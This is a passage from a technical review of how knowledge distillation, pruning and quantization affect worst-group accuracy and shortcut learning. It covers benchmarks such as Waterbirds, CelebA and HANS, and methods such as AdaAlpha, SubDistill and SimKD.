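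Results from repeated distillation fit this explanation. In a separate run on the same data, accuracy on the ten worst classes was 3.0% without a teacher, 0.9% after distillation, and zero when that distilled student became the teacher for another student. Average accuracy hardly changed, at 44.2%, 45.5% and 45.2% respectively.

Their main remedy, AdaAlpha, replaces the single teacher weight with one for each class:

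α_y = max(0, mean over held-out examples of class y of [p_y − average probability of the other classes])

where p_y is the teacher's probability for the true class. With 100 classes, α_y is nearly the same as the teacher's average probability for the true class. The student therefore relies on the teacher for classes that the teacher knows well and on the true labels for the rest. On the skewed CIFAR-100, AdaAlpha raised the average to 48.6% and the ten worst classes to 4.2%, better than either standard distillation or no teacher. On ImageNet, it raised the ten worst classes from 22.0% to 23.2%, still slightly below the 23.6% of a network without a teacher. It did not help the 100 worst classes of a skewed ImageNet, which stayed at 1.1%.

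AdaAlpha gives the true labels more influence on hard cases, but in Lee and Lee's experiments, worst-group accuracy was lower when the true labels had more weight. The results probably differ because the teachers did. Lukasik and colleagues used ordinary teachers that were often wrong about the hard classes, so the labels were a better guide there, while Lee and Lee used robust teachers that were accurate on the rare groups.

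AdaAlpha as it stands also would not solve the Waterbirds problem, because it gives all waterbirds the same teacher weight. An ordinary teacher is right about most waterbirds, so that weight would be high. The student would then copy the teacher closely even on waterbirds on land, where the teacher is much less reliable.

### Temperature and the teacher's class-by-class errors

Mohammadshahi and Ioannou found that temperature affects how closely a student's strengths and weaknesses match its teacher's. They divided each network's accuracy on a class by its overall accuracy, then counted the classes where this ratio differed significantly between two kinds of network. They trained five networks of each kind and used α = 0.8. The results below are for a ResNet-50 teacher and a ResNet-18 student on ImageNet.

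| Temperature | Student's average accuracy | Classes that differ from the teacher | Classes that differ from a student without a teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 68.9% | 314 | 77 |
| 10 | 70.8% | 86 | 408 |
| 40 | 69.0% | 238 | 223 |

As the temperature rose from 2 to 10, the student's accuracies became more like the teacher's and less like those of a ResNet-18 trained alone. This is consistent with students inheriting their teacher's pattern of errors. If so, a higher temperature should help when the teacher is good on the hard cases and harm when it is not, though Mohammadshahi and Ioannou did not test a robust teacher.

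The counts do not show that hard classes suffer, because they include classes that improved. They are also somewhat inflated, because the researchers tested each class at the 5% significance level and describe no correction for the number of tests. About 50 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes could therefore appear to differ by chance, which is a small part of a count of 408. On CIFAR-100, chance could account for all five of the 100 classes that differed between the students with and without a teacher at the lowest temperature.

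*Residual-as-Teacher* (2026) argues more generally that changing the temperature can reduce the effect of a teacher's systematic errors but doesn't change the student's objective, which is to imitate the teacher.

### Demographic groups

Mohammadshahi and Ioannou's results for demographic groups are more favourable to distillation. Their main measure, the equalized odds difference, is the larger of the gaps between groups in true positive rate and false positive rate, so zero means the groups have equal rates.

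For the smiling task, they distilled a ResNet-50 into a ResNet-18. They also distilled BERT into DistilBERT on HateXplain, where the networks classified social media posts as toxic or not, and compared posts that referred to gender or race with posts that did not. The table gives the gaps in percentage points.

| Task and grouping | Teacher | Student without a teacher | Distilled, τ = 1 | Distilled, τ = 9 |
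|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling, by age | 4.69 | 6.11 | 6.02 | 5.14 |
| Toxic posts, by gender | 1.63 | 4.79 | 4.35 | 1.28 |
| Toxic posts, by race | 1.13 | 6.41 | 6.18 | 2.99 |

An ordinary teacher reduced the gap in every case, especially at the higher temperature. The trend reversed at extreme temperatures. For smiling, the gap was 4.98 points at τ = 10 but 6.05 at τ = 40, almost the same as without a teacher. Mohammadshahi and Ioannou attribute this to the teacher's probabilities being nearly equal at such temperatures and so carrying little information. Their published loss also lacks the τ² factor that normally keeps the teacher term from shrinking as the temperature rises. If they also left it out in training, raising the temperature reduced the teacher's influence too, and the experiment can't separate that effect from the loss of information.

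They also report that students can become fairer than their teachers. The equalized odds difference supports this for gender in HateXplain, but elsewhere the claim depends on the demographic parity difference, which is the gap between groups in how often the network predicts a label, whether correctly or not. On Trifeature, an artificial set of coloured and textured shapes, the teacher classified every test image correctly but had a parity difference of 3.64 points across colours. The student counts as fairer by this measure because its parity difference was 3.10 points, although its accuracy was only 92.8%.

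The equalized odds difference, like the group gap, can shrink when the better-served group gets worse. Mohammadshahi and Ioannou do not report worst-group accuracy, so their results do not show whether the worst-served group gained as much as the smaller gaps imply.

Lukasik and colleagues found a more uneven effect on UCI Adult, a dataset for predicting whether a person earns at least $50,000. Their teacher was a random forest, which combined 500 decision trees, and their student was a single tree. At α = 0.9, distillation raised the student's accuracy from 76.2% to 79.3%, with both income classes weighted equally. Among 20 groups defined by race, sex and income, accuracy rose in twelve, fell in seven and stayed the same in one.

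Their main examples of harm are accuracy losses of 5.9 points for low-income Asian and Pacific Islander men and 2.4 points for high-income Black women. But high-income Asian and Pacific Islander men gained 19.6 points and high-income Black men gained 9.5. Low-income white men, presumably one of the largest groups, lost 2.2 points. The effect on men depended mainly on income, with accuracy falling by 2.2 points for low-income men overall and rising by 8.4 for high-income men. The student had become more likely to predict a high income for men, rather than less accurate on rare groups in general.

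In *Fairness Implications of GNN-to-MLP Knowledge Distillation* (2025), however, Capetz, Sun and Subramonian distilled graph neural networks, which use the links between data points, into ordinary fully connected networks and found that this generally reduced fairness. The effect of an ordinary teacher on demographic groups therefore seems to vary with the models and the data.

### Pruning and quantization on CelebA

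Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues (2020) came closest to testing worst-group accuracy under another kind of compression, in *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models*. They trained ResNet-18 networks to recognise blond hair in CelebA and gradually pruned the smallest weights during training. They trained 30 networks at each of six pruning levels, which removed from 30% to 99% of the weights.

The paper gives error rates by sex, averaged over ten networks. The false-negative rate for men is the share of blond men that the networks classify as not blond, so subtracting it from 100% gives the accuracy on CelebA's usual worst group. The other error rates convert to group accuracies in the same way.

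| Group | No pruning | 95% of weights pruned | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blond men | 37.4% | 32.1% | −5.3 |
| Blond women | 80.9% | 73.2% | −7.7 |
| Non-blond men | 99.1% | 98.6% | −0.5 |
| Non-blond women | 95.9% | 95.6% | −0.3 |
| Average | 94.7% | 93.4% | −1.3 |

Pruning reduced worst-group accuracy about four times as much as average accuracy. But blond women lost even more accuracy than blond men, although the training set contains about 16 times as many blond women. The pruned networks failed to identify more blond people of both sexes as blond and changed little on everyone else. This looks more like a loss on the less common label than a greater reliance on gender, because networks that relied more on gender should have become more likely to classify women as blond rather than less.

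Hooker and colleagues emphasise a different comparison. Pruning increased the false-positive rate by 50% for men and 6% for women, relative to the original rates. In absolute terms, the rate for men rose from 0.93% to 1.39%, and this increase applies to non-blond men, a very common group. Relative changes in small error rates can therefore mislead readers about which group lost the most accuracy.

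For quantization, the researchers converted trained networks to 8-bit numbers by two methods. Average accuracy fell from 94.73% to 94.65% with both, but the paper does not break down the quantized networks' errors by group. The researchers counted the images for which the majority prediction of 30 compressed networks differed from that of 30 uncompressed ones. There were 404 and 414 such images for the two quantization methods, 555 for 30% pruning, and 5,057 for 95% pruning.

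The quantized networks classified only 48% or 49% of these images correctly, partly because of how the researchers chose the images. The two majority predictions differ on each image, so with only two possible labels, one of them must be wrong. Hooker and colleagues show that uncommon attributes are overrepresented among the images affected by pruning. They describe their findings as consistent across pruning and quantization, but the published numbers do not show whether 8-bit quantization lowers accuracy on blond men.

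Distillation may reverse some of the bias that pruning adds. The survey *Model Compression Techniques in Biometrics Applications* (2024) describes work by Blakeney and colleagues in which pruning increased bias and further training with distillation removed part of the increase.

### Shortcut tests for compressed language models

In *Robustness Challenges in Model Distillation and Pruning for Natural Language Understanding*, Du, Mukherjee and colleagues (2021) tested compressed versions of BERT on data designed to expose reliance on shortcuts. They trained the models on MultiNLI and tested them on HANS, a set of 30,000 artificial sentence pairs on which models that use shortcuts do badly. For FEVER, a fact-checking task in which the wording of a claim often reveals the answer, they used two "symmetric" test sets designed to counter this bias.

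All the compressed networks below have about 66 million parameters, compared with BERT's 109 million. The last two are small versions of BERT made without distillation. Scores are percentage accuracies averaged over three runs, and the last column gives accuracy on the first symmetric set.

| Network | MultiNLI | HANS | FEVER | FEVER, symmetric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 84.2 | 59.8 | 86.2 | 58.9 |
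| BERT with 40% of weights pruned | 84.0 | 54.7 | 86.4 | 57.2 |
| DistilBERT | 82.3 | 51.2 | 84.5 | 51.9 |
| MiniLM, another distilled BERT | 83.1 | 51.4 | 84.2 | 53.4 |
| First six layers of BERT | 80.8 | 51.6 | 84.4 | 52.6 |
| Six-layer BERT pretrained from scratch | 81.6 | 52.2 | 85.8 | 54.7 |

Pruning 40% of BERT's weights lowered its accuracy by only 0.2 points on MultiNLI but by 5.1 on HANS. Removing 28 of its 144 attention heads, the units that relate words to one another, lowered MultiNLI accuracy by at most 0.2 points and HANS accuracy by 4.3 to 6.1. DistilBERT scored 1.9 points lower than BERT on MultiNLI and 8.6 lower on HANS.

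These losses are not directly comparable with losses in worst-group accuracy. HANS consists of artificial sentences, so unfamiliar wording, as well as a failed shortcut, may lower a network's accuracy. BERT also scored only about ten points above the roughly 50% expected from guessing, and DistilBERT lost almost all of that margin.

Du and colleagues argue that distillation contributes significantly to the loss, because the two distilled networks have slightly higher bias scores than the two small networks made without distillation. A score above 1 means that a network's relative drop in accuracy on the shortcut tests is larger than BERT's. Averaged over three tasks, the score is 1.159 for DistilBERT and 1.162 for MiniLM, compared with 1.155 for BERT's first six layers and 1.130 for the network pretrained from scratch. These differences are small, and the paper doesn't report the spread between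 runs. Most of the loss appears in all four small networks, so it probably comes from their size.

The DistilBERT and MiniLM models in this comparison were also distilled from a general-purpose BERT, before Du and colleagues trained them on the labels for each task. When they instead distilled a task-trained BERT into MiniLM, with a teacher weight of 0.9, HANS accuracy rose from 51.4% to 53.7% and accuracy on the first symmetric FEVER set rose from 53.4% to 56.5%. BERT had no special training against shortcuts, so an ordinary teacher can make a student somewhat more robust than the labels alone do. Some of Lee and Lee's gains over ordinary training might therefore have come from having any teacher, although those gains were much larger than the two or three points here.

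The models in all these studies are classifiers, and the largest language model among them is BERT. The results do not show how pruned, quantized or distilled generative language models would perform on similar tests.

Du and colleagues also looked at where the pruned networks' errors occurred, using an existing division of MultiNLI's development set into easy pairs, which a model can solve with shortcuts, and hard pairs. The accuracy gap between the two was 16.1 points with 40% of the weights pruned and 22.7 points with 85% pruned. They used this pattern to design a remedy called Robust Model Compression:

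1. Prune BERT to five different levels and measure each training example's loss at every level.
2. Treat examples whose loss varies little as easy and examples whose loss varies a lot as hard.
3. Soften the teacher's probabilities more for easy examples, then train the student on them with a teacher weight of 0.9.

The softening raises each probability to a power d between a chosen minimum and 1, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1, which is the same as using a temperature of 1/d for that example. On MultiNLI the minimum was 0.5, so the temperature ranged from 1 for the hardest examples to 2 for the easiest. The student gets less confident targets on the examples where a shortcut is most likely to work.

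With this method, MiniLM reached 57.8% on HANS, still two points below BERT but above standard distillation (53.7%) and a version of JTT (55.7%). Compared with training on the labels alone, the method raised MiniLM's accuracy on the hard MultiNLI pairs from 73.2% to 74.9%, while accuracy on the easy pairs fell only from 90.9% to 90.6%.

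## Why can a student match a robust teacher and still learn the shortcut?

In a dataset such as Waterbirds, the bird and the background usually indicate the same label. A robust teacher gives a waterbird on water a high score for "waterbird", and a student can reproduce that score by recognising the bird, the water or both. The distillation loss can be equally low in each case, so these images do little to make the student rely on the bird rather than the background.

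High agreement with the teacher is weak evidence that a student is robust. If the teacher was right about every Waterbirds training image, a student could be wrong about all the images whose background conflicts with the bird type and still agree with the teacher on 95% of the set. *Distilled Circuits* (2025), a study of how distillation changes a network's internals, similarly argues that a student may reproduce its teacher's predictions through different mechanisms, which could make it less robust.

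### An illustration with two features

The following toy case is an illustration and uses no real data. Let c stand for the bird and s for the background. Each is +1 if it points to "waterbird" and −1 if it points to "landbird". The teacher uses only the bird, and its score is 4c. The student's score is

a·c + b·s

and training has to find the numbers a and b. The loss is the average squared difference between the two scores, which is what the usual teacher term amounts to at very high temperatures.

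Suppose the bird and the background agree in every training image. Then s = c, the student's score is (a + b)·c, and the loss is (4 − a − b)². Every pair with a + b = 4 fits perfectly, including a = 4, b = 0, which uses only the bird, and a = 0, b = 4, which uses only the background. Because the loss depends only on a + b, gradient descent from a = b = 0 changes both numbers by the same amount at each step and stops at a = b = 2. For a waterbird on land, the teacher's score is 4 and the student's is 2 − 2 = 0, which favors neither class.

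The result is worse if the background is a stronger signal than the bird. If s is ±2 instead of ±1, gradient descent changes b twice as fast as a and stops at a = 0.8, b = 1.6. The student's score for a waterbird on land is then 0.8 − 3.2 = −2.4, so it misclassifies the bird with some confidence.

Now go back to s = ±1 and suppose that 5% of the training images conflict, as in Waterbirds. The loss becomes

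0.95·(4 − a − b)² + 0.05·(4 − a + b)²

and its only minimum is at a = 4, b = 0. The training data now identify the right solution, but gradient descent approaches it slowly. The 95% of images that agree correct the error in a + b, while only the 5% that conflict correct the error in a − b, so the error in a − b shrinks 19 times more slowly. When the error in a + b has fallen to 1% of its initial value, the error in a − b is still at 78%. At that point a is about 2.4 and b about 1.5, and the student's score for a waterbird on land is 0.9 instead of 4. The answer is right, but in a real image a little noise could reverse it.

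This toy teacher is equally confident about every bird, so its scores contain no more information than the true labels. A real teacher's confidence varies, which can help the student. Suppose half of the birds are easy to see (c = ±1.5) and half are partly hidden (c = ±0.5), while the background is always ±1. The teacher's scores are then ±6 and ±2, and the only student that matches all of them has a = 4 and b = 0, even if the bird and the background never conflict. The true labels can't help in this way because they are the same for clear and partly hidden birds. This may partly explain why Lee and Lee's students were more robust when they learned from the teacher alone. Learning is still slow because, in this version, gradient descent corrects one combination of a and b about 18 times more slowly than the other.

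Some evidence suggests that outputs carry this kind of information in practice. In *What Knowledge Gets Distilled in Knowledge Distillation?*, Ojha, Li and colleagues (2023) tested whether students learn to locate objects as their teachers do, are fooled by the same adversarial images and ignore the same changes in the data. They found that existing distillation methods can pass on such properties indirectly.

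### Controlled tests of the argument

Wu, Lubana and colleagues (2023) ran an experiment that closely resembles the toy case in *What Mechanisms Does Knowledge Distillation Distill?*. Their inputs were strings of bits. The label was whether one part of the string contained an odd or even number of ones, and a control bit determined which part. The string also contained a few extra bits for which odd or even was much easier to compute. They trained the teacher on the hard task alone, then distilled it without true labels on data in which the easy answer matched the label in a chosen share of the examples. In the test data, the extra bits were random.

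When the easy value matched in every distillation example, the student never learned the hard task. At every lower share of matching examples, the student eventually learned it, but it needed more training steps as the share rose. The pattern was the same for a simple fully connected network and a small transformer.

Wu and colleagues also built images that each joined a photograph to a picture of clothing and included a box of random pixels, whose position could depend on the label. In one case, the teacher's training data included the box but no clothing, while in the distillation data the clothing matched the box. The student learned to classify images from the clothing, although its teacher never had. A student can therefore learn a shortcut its teacher lacks, because the shortcut agrees with the teacher's outputs on the distillation data.

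One possible remedy is Jacobian matching, which trains the student to match how the teacher's output changes when the input changes slightly. In the toy case, the teacher's score changes by 4 for each unit of c and not at all with s. A student that matched both rates would need a = 4 and b = 0, even if the features always agreed. *Knowledge Transfer with Jacobian Matching* (Srinivas and Fleuret, 2018) showed that this is equivalent to matching the teacher's soft targets with noise added to the inputs, so the student is in effect trained on the teacher's outputs at many points near each training example.

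In Wu and colleagues' tests, Jacobian matching was less effective than the toy case suggests. It made the student learn the hard bit task faster, but only if the data included some examples in which the easy bits did not reveal the answer. Its effect on the images was subtle. The researchers warn that their results depend on the dataset and may not generalize.

### Wading birds with digits in the corner

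Chormai, Müller and Montavon (2026), in *Investigating the Robustness of Subtask Distillation under Spurious Correlation*, tested distillation with training photographs in which the true and spurious features always agreed. Their teachers were standard ImageNet classifiers, and the students had to learn only five of the 1,000 classes: spoonbills, flamingos, cranes, limpkins and bustards. The researchers pasted a handwritten MNIST digit into one corner of some images, covering a sixteenth of the image. Each kind of bird had its own digit in the training images (0 for spoonbills, 1 for flamingos and so on), but the digits in the test images were random.

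Digits appeared in 0%, 50% or 100% of the images, with the same share in training and testing. The teachers were robust to this shortcut because they had learned the birds from images without the digits, not because anyone had debiased them. The students started from random parameters and learned from the teacher without true labels (α = 1).

The experiment covered three pairs of networks:

- a ResNet-18 teacher and a narrower ResNet-18 student
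- a WideResNet-101 teacher and MobileNetV4, a much smaller network for mobile devices
- ViT-B/16, a transformer for images, and EfficientFormerV2, a smaller transformer

The researchers compared output distillation with four layer-wise methods, which also match the two networks at four internal layers. Attention transfer (AT) matches maps of where each layer responds most strongly. Variational information distillation (VID) maximises the information that the student's layers share with the teacher's. VKD matches features through an adapter that preserves distances. SubDistill matches only the part of each layer that matters most for the task. The table gives percentage accuracy on all test images, averaged over three runs.

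| Student | Images with digits | Teacher | Output only | AT | VID | VKD | SubDistill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small ResNet-18 | 0% | 98.0 | 90.8 | 91.3 | 92.3 | 92.0 | 93.6 |
| Small ResNet-18 | 50% | 97.6 | 83.9 | 86.9 | 91.6 | 89.1 | 91.7 |
| Small ResNet-18 | 100% | 97.2 | 45.6 | 52.0 | 61.6 | 57.2 | 86.4 |
| MobileNetV4 | 0% | 98.4 | 90.0 | 91.3 | 90.5 | 91.1 | 96.8 |
| MobileNetV4 | 50% | 98.0 | 62.7 | 63.3 | 67.1 | 75.1 | 92.7 |
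| MobileNetV4 | 100% | 98.4 | 32.0 | 29.3 | 28.4 | 30.7 | 66.9 |
| EfficientFormerV2 | 0% | 99.6 | 91.9 | 93.3 | 94.0 | 95.7 | 96.4 |
| EfficientFormerV2 | 50% | 99.6 | 72.7 | 73.3 | 76.8 | 73.7 | 92.1 |
| EfficientFormerV2 | 100% | 99.6 | 24.0 | 24.3 | 28.1 | 28.5 | 58.3 |

The digits barely affected the teachers, but with digits on every image, the output-only students' accuracy fell to 45.6%, 32.0% and 24.0%. Random guessing gives 20%, and so does using only the digit, because a random digit matches the bird about one time in five. True labels can't have caused these drops, since the students never used any.

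These scores are averages over all test images, including the fifth whose digit happens to match, so they are not worst-group accuracies. If the output-only students classified all the matching images correctly, they got about 32%, 15% and 5% of the others right. On the same assumption, SubDistill got 83%, 59% and 48%. Accuracy on the worst combination of bird and digit would be no higher than these figures.

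The results at 50% are more surprising, because half of the training images had no digit and the students could have learned the birds from those. Chormai, Hashemi and colleagues (2026) trained the same output-only students on smaller sets of images without digits in *Distilling Lightweight Domain Experts from Large ML Models by Identifying Relevant Subspaces*, the paper that introduced SubDistill. With only a quarter of the available images, MobileNetV4 reached 77.1% and EfficientFormerV2 84.9%. In the digit experiment, they had more digit-free images than that, plus an equal number with digits, but scored 62.7% and 72.7%. The test images differ, so the comparison is not exact, but it suggests that discarding the images with digits would have been better than training on them.

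### Are layer-wise methods more robust in general?

Chormai, Müller and Montavon conclude that layer-wise methods, especially SubDistill, are steadier than output distillation when spurious correlations are strong. The claim about layer-wise methods in general holds only for the ResNet pair. With digits on every image, AT, VID and VKD beat output distillation by 6 to 16 points on that pair. They all scored slightly below it on MobileNetV4 and at most 4.5 points above it on EfficientFormerV2. Standard errors are as large as 3.9 points for MobileNetV4 and 2.3 for EfficientFormerV2, so for these two students the three methods did about as badly as output distillation.

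At 50%, the three methods helped a little more, although only VKD on MobileNetV4 gained more than 10 points. The paper reports that layer-wise methods other than SubDistill lost up to 20 points at this level, but the largest loss in its table is 28 points, for AT on MobileNetV4.

SubDistill is clearly better than the rest, but with digits on every image it still lost 7 points on the ResNet student, 30 on MobileNetV4 and 38 on EfficientFormerV2. Given these losses, the paper's description of the advanced methods as "fairly robust" is generous.

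All of the methods also benefited from a validation set that a developer might not have. The researchers made it by holding out 20% of the training images and giving them random digits. They used it to decide when to stop training and to choose the weight of the layer losses from five values between 0.01 and 100. A developer who hadn't noticed the shortcut would have a validation set in which the digits matched the birds, and might well choose a student that relied on the digits. Output distillation has no layer weight to choose, so it probably benefited less from the random digits than the other methods. All three researchers also helped to develop SubDistill, so an independent test would be useful.

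Two further analyses also suggest that the students had switched to the digit. The researchers plotted the final features of the ResNet students trained with digits on every image. The output-only student's features clustered by digit, and the other baselines' did so to a lesser degree. SubDistill's clustered by bird, like the teacher's. The researchers also covered one patch of each image at a time, or swapped the digit for another, and measured how much the student's output changed. Output-only and VID students depended mainly on the corner with the digit. Of the methods in this test, only SubDistill produced a student whose pattern of dependence correlated positively with the teacher's.

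### How SubDistill uses the teacher's internal layers

SubDistill adds the following loss at each of the four layers, averaged over the training images:

‖V(a_S − μ_S) − Uᵀ(a_T − μ_T)‖²

- a_S and a_T are the student's and the teacher's activations for an image, and μ_S and μ_T are their averages.
- U selects K directions from the teacher's activations, where K is the width of the student's layer.
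- V rotates or reflects the student's activations so that they can line up with the selected directions.

The method has four steps:

1. For each image, calculate the teacher's margin, which is the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of its top two classes. Then calculate how sensitive this margin is to each activation in the layer.
2. Choose as U the directions in which the activations contribute most to the margin. Two extra terms stabilise the choice by also favouring directions in which the activations or the sensitivities are large.
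3. Train the student with the layer losses and the usual output loss, adjusting V at the same time.
4. Divide each layer's loss by the typical size of its target, so that a single weight can balance all the layer losses against the output loss.

V has to be orthogonal, so it can't stretch, shrink or discard any direction. Many older methods use an unrestricted linear map, which can make up for differences between the two networks that the student should have learned to remove. Chormai, Hashemi and colleagues prove that if SubDistill's loss at a layer reaches zero, the student's activations have the same geometry as the selected part of the teacher's.

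The success of SubDistill suggests that a teacher's internal layers can show which feature it uses even when its outputs do not. In the digit experiment, a "1" in the corner is enough to predict the label "flamingo" but not the bird's pose, outline or beak shape, all of which can affect the teacher's activations. A student that used only the digit could reproduce the average activations for flamingos but not the differences between flamingos. To reduce the loss further, it would have to use features of the bird. Selecting directions by their effect on the margin should also remove much of what the teacher's layers encode about the digit, because the digit has almost no effect on the teacher's decisions.

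However, access to the internal layers is not enough. AT, VID and VKD used the same four layers and still failed on the two larger pairs. VKD has an orthogonal adapter, so orthogonality doesn't explain the difference either.

Some of SubDistill's advantage may come from easier optimisation. Chormai, Hashemi and colleagues removed its components one at a time on six small classification tasks without digits. Leaving out μ_S, the student's average activation, lowered accuracy by 3.4 to 13.2 points. Replacing the task-relevant directions with ordinary principal components, the directions in which the teacher's activations vary most, changed it by −1.6 to +2.0 points. The average matters because activations with a non-zero mean make the loss far steeper in one direction than in the others, which slows gradient descent in the shallow directions, much like the slow correction of a − b in the toy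 case. Neither SubDistill paper repeats these tests on images with digits, so it is unclear which component protects the student from the shortcut.

### Distillation on unrelated images

If the problem comes from images in which the true and spurious features agree, a developer could distil the teacher on different images. Lee and Lee tried this with their group DRO teachers for Waterbirds and CelebA. They copied the teacher's last layer into the student and trained the rest of the student to match the teacher's final features on ImageNet images. They needed no labels for these images and no group labels beyond those used to train the teacher.

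SimKD also copies the last layer and matches features, but it is a useful comparison because it uses the original skewed images. The table gives percentage accuracies on Waterbirds, with the corrected group names.

| Group | Teacher | Student, Waterbirds images | Student, ImageNet images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 93.4 | 89.4 | 85.0 |
| Landbirds on water | 90.8 | 71.4 | 82.1 |
| Waterbirds on land | 91.0 | 84.6 | 90.4 |
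| Waterbirds on water | 91.7 | 92.1 | 91.1 |

The student's worst-group accuracy was 71.4% when it learned from the skewed Waterbirds images and 82.1% when it learned from ImageNet, but the accuracy gap between backgrounds is more informative. The teacher was 2.6 points less accurate on landbirds with water backgrounds than with land backgrounds. This gap grew to 18.0 points in the Waterbirds student but was 2.9 in the ImageNet student. For waterbirds, the teacher's gap of 0.7 points grew to 7.5 in the Waterbirds student and stayed at 0.7 in the ImageNet student. The ImageNet student was 8 or 9 points less accurate than the teacher on landbirds, but it lost about the same amount on both backgrounds, so it had become worse at recognising landbirds without relying more on the background.

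This is good evidence that a student can learn the shortcut from the skewed images themselves, even when it matches the teacher's features and its loss uses no true labels.

On CelebA, by contrast, the ImageNet student's worst-group accuracy was 80.6%, compared with 89.0% for the student that learned from CelebA's own images and 90.7% for the teacher. Its accuracy fell by 10.1 points on blond men but by only 2.0 on blond women. Unrelated images such as ImageNet's remove the original correlation, but one possible reason for the drop is that ImageNet consists mostly of objects and animals, so it may give a student little practice with the features that the teacher uses to recognise blond men.

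Standard output distillation at α = 1 on the original skewed images reached worst-group accuracies of 84.9% and 84.4% on the two datasets, better than feature matching on ImageNet. Changing the images was not the best option Lee and Lee tested, but it worked surprisingly well given that it used no images of the kind the student would later have to classify.

### Do students fail because they never match the teacher?

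The argument so far assumes that the student matches its teacher on the training images. Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) found in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* that students often don't. They compared two explanations for the mismatch between students and teachers on test images. One, which they call identifiability, is that the distillation data do not distinguish a faithful student from an unfaithful one. The other is poor optimisation, where the data are sufficient but the training algorithm fails to find a student that fits them. The toy case has an identifiability problem when the features always agree and an optimisation problem when they conflict in 5% of the examples.

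In their main test of optimisation, Stanton and colleagues distilled a ResNet-20 into an identical ResNet-20 on CIFAR-100, without true labels. The student was therefore large enough to copy the teacher exactly. But after 300 passes through the data, the two networks chose the same class for only 78.95% of the training images. After 5,000 passes they agreed on 83.3%, and a different optimiser, Adam, did no better.

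The researchers then started the student from a mixture of random parameters and the trained teacher's parameters. When the teacher's share was 25% or less, the trained student still disagreed with the teacher on many images. When the share was 37.5% or more, agreement rose to nearly 100%. The student evidently had parameter settings that matched the teacher, but ordinary training did not reach them from a random start.

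More varied data did not solve the problem. With a group of five ResNet-56 networks as the teacher, standard cropping and flipping at τ = 4 gave 84.5% agreement on test images, and the best of the other strategies gave about 86%. Adding noise or unrelated images made the results worse. This is compatible with Lee and Lee's success with ImageNet on Waterbirds, because Stanton and colleagues matched outputs rather than features, and their original data had no known shortcut for the extra images to break. They also found that extra images can raise agreement on the test set but make the teacher harder to match on the training set.

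Nagarajan, Menon and colleagues (2023), in *On student-teacher deviations in distillation*, replied that the mismatches between student and teacher follow a pattern. In more than 20 image and text settings, students tended to exaggerate their teachers' confidence. On images, when a teacher was unsure, its student was usually even less confident.

Their explanation applies directly to the toy case. For linear regression, they show that gradient descent for a time t covers a fraction 1 − e^(−λt) of the distance to the solution in each direction, where λ measures how strongly the data vary in that direction. If a teacher learned from the labels in this way for a time T, its student covers only the product of two such fractions:

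(1 − e^(−λt)) · (1 − e^(−λT))

In the toy data with 5% conflicting examples, λ is 19 times larger for a + b than for a − b. If an ordinary teacher trains until it is 99% of the way to the right value of a + b, it is only 22% of the way to the right value of a − b, and its student, trained for the same time, gets about 5% of the way. A fully robust teacher would already have the right value of a − b, so its student would be limited only by its own slow learning and would reach 22%.

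Nagarajan and colleagues think this tendency often helps. When they gave some CIFAR-100 images wrong labels, students fitted those images even less closely than their teachers did, and a ResNet-56 student gained 3% over a teacher with the same architecture. Ignoring a few images that go against the main pattern is useful when their labels are wrong, but waterbirds on land also go against the main pattern and are labelled correctly, so the same tendency could lower worst-group accuracy. The researchers did not test this.

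Poor optimisation is unlikely to be the main reason students fail when every training image has a digit on it. A student could match the teacher's class on almost every training image by reading the digit, and only small differences in the teacher's confidence would count against this shortcut. Better optimisation might help the student learn from those differences, but no training image has a digit that conflicts with its class.

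For Waterbirds, where 5% of images conflict with the shortcut, both explanations are plausible, and so is memorisation. As can happen in ordinary training, a student could match the teacher on the 56 training images of waterbirds on land by memorising them, without learning to recognise waterbirds on land in new images. Longer training would not fix that. Measuring agreement with the teacher separately for each group, on training and test images, would help distinguish these causes. Low agreement on the 56 training images would point to optimisation, while high agreement there and low agreement on new images of waterbirds on land would point to memorisation. Stanton and colleagues' figures can't be used to distinguish them, because they average over all images and come from data without a known shortcut.

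## Do feature matching, a copied last layer or several teachers preserve more robustness?

None of these variants has reliably preserved more worst-group accuracy than output distillation from one robust teacher at α = 1. Copying the teacher's last layer and matching its features raised worst-group accuracy on CelebA but lowered it sharply on Waterbirds. Students of ten robust teachers lost roughly as much worst-group accuracy as students of one. Matching explanations, which are heatmaps of how each pixel affects a prediction, did better on two artificial datasets, but its inventors did not measure worst-group accuracy.

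### How SimKD copies the last layer

Chen, Mei and colleagues (2022) introduced SimKD, short for simple knowledge distillation, in *Knowledge Distillation With the Reused Teacher Classifier*. The method treats a network as two parts: a feature extractor φ, which is every layer except the last, and the last layer g, which turns the features into scores for the labels. It has four steps:

1. Copy the teacher's last layer g_T into the student and freeze it, so that training can't change it.
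2. If the student has fewer features than the teacher, add a trainable projector Π. ResNet-18 has 512 final features and ResNet-50 has 2,048, so Lee and Lee's image students need a projector. BERT and DistilBERT both have 768, so the text students don't.
3. Train the projector and the rest of the student to minimise ‖Π(φ_S(x)) − φ_T(x)‖², averaged over the training set.
4. Classify new examples with g_T(Π(φ_S(x))).

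The loss uses neither the true labels nor the teacher's outputs. Chen and colleagues point out that if the two networks' features align perfectly, the student performs exactly as well as the teacher. It would then also match the teacher's accuracy on every group. In practice the match is imperfect, so the student's worst-group accuracy depends on which images have poorly matched features.

### SimKD compared with output distillation

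Lee and Lee ran SimKD on all four datasets with their group DRO teachers. Each cell shows average accuracy, then worst-group accuracy, in per cent.

| Dataset | Robust teacher | Output distillation, α = 1 | SimKD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 91.9 / 90.8 | 88.6 / 84.9 | 82.1 / 71.4 |
| CelebA | 92.9 / 90.7 | 93.7 / 84.4 | 93.0 / 89.0 |
| CivilComments | 85.0 / 78.9 | 85.0 / 74.0 | 87.0 / 74.0 |
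| MultiNLI | 80.3 / 78.8 | 57.3 / 51.0 | 70.7 / 64.1 |

SimKD's worst-group accuracy is 13.5 points lower than output distillation's on Waterbirds, 4.6 points higher on CelebA and the same on CivilComments. On MultiNLI it is 13.1 points higher, but average accuracy is also 13.4 points higher, so the gap between them is almost the same (6.6 points with SimKD and 6.3 with output distillation). SimKD seems to have improved DistilBERT's poor overall performance on this dataset without making it less dependent on negation words.

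For the SimKD student trained on Waterbirds images, most of the loss came from landbirds on water, as the earlier table of group scores shows. The student scored 19.4 points below its teacher on that group, which accounts for about 7.5 of the 9.8 points it lost on average.

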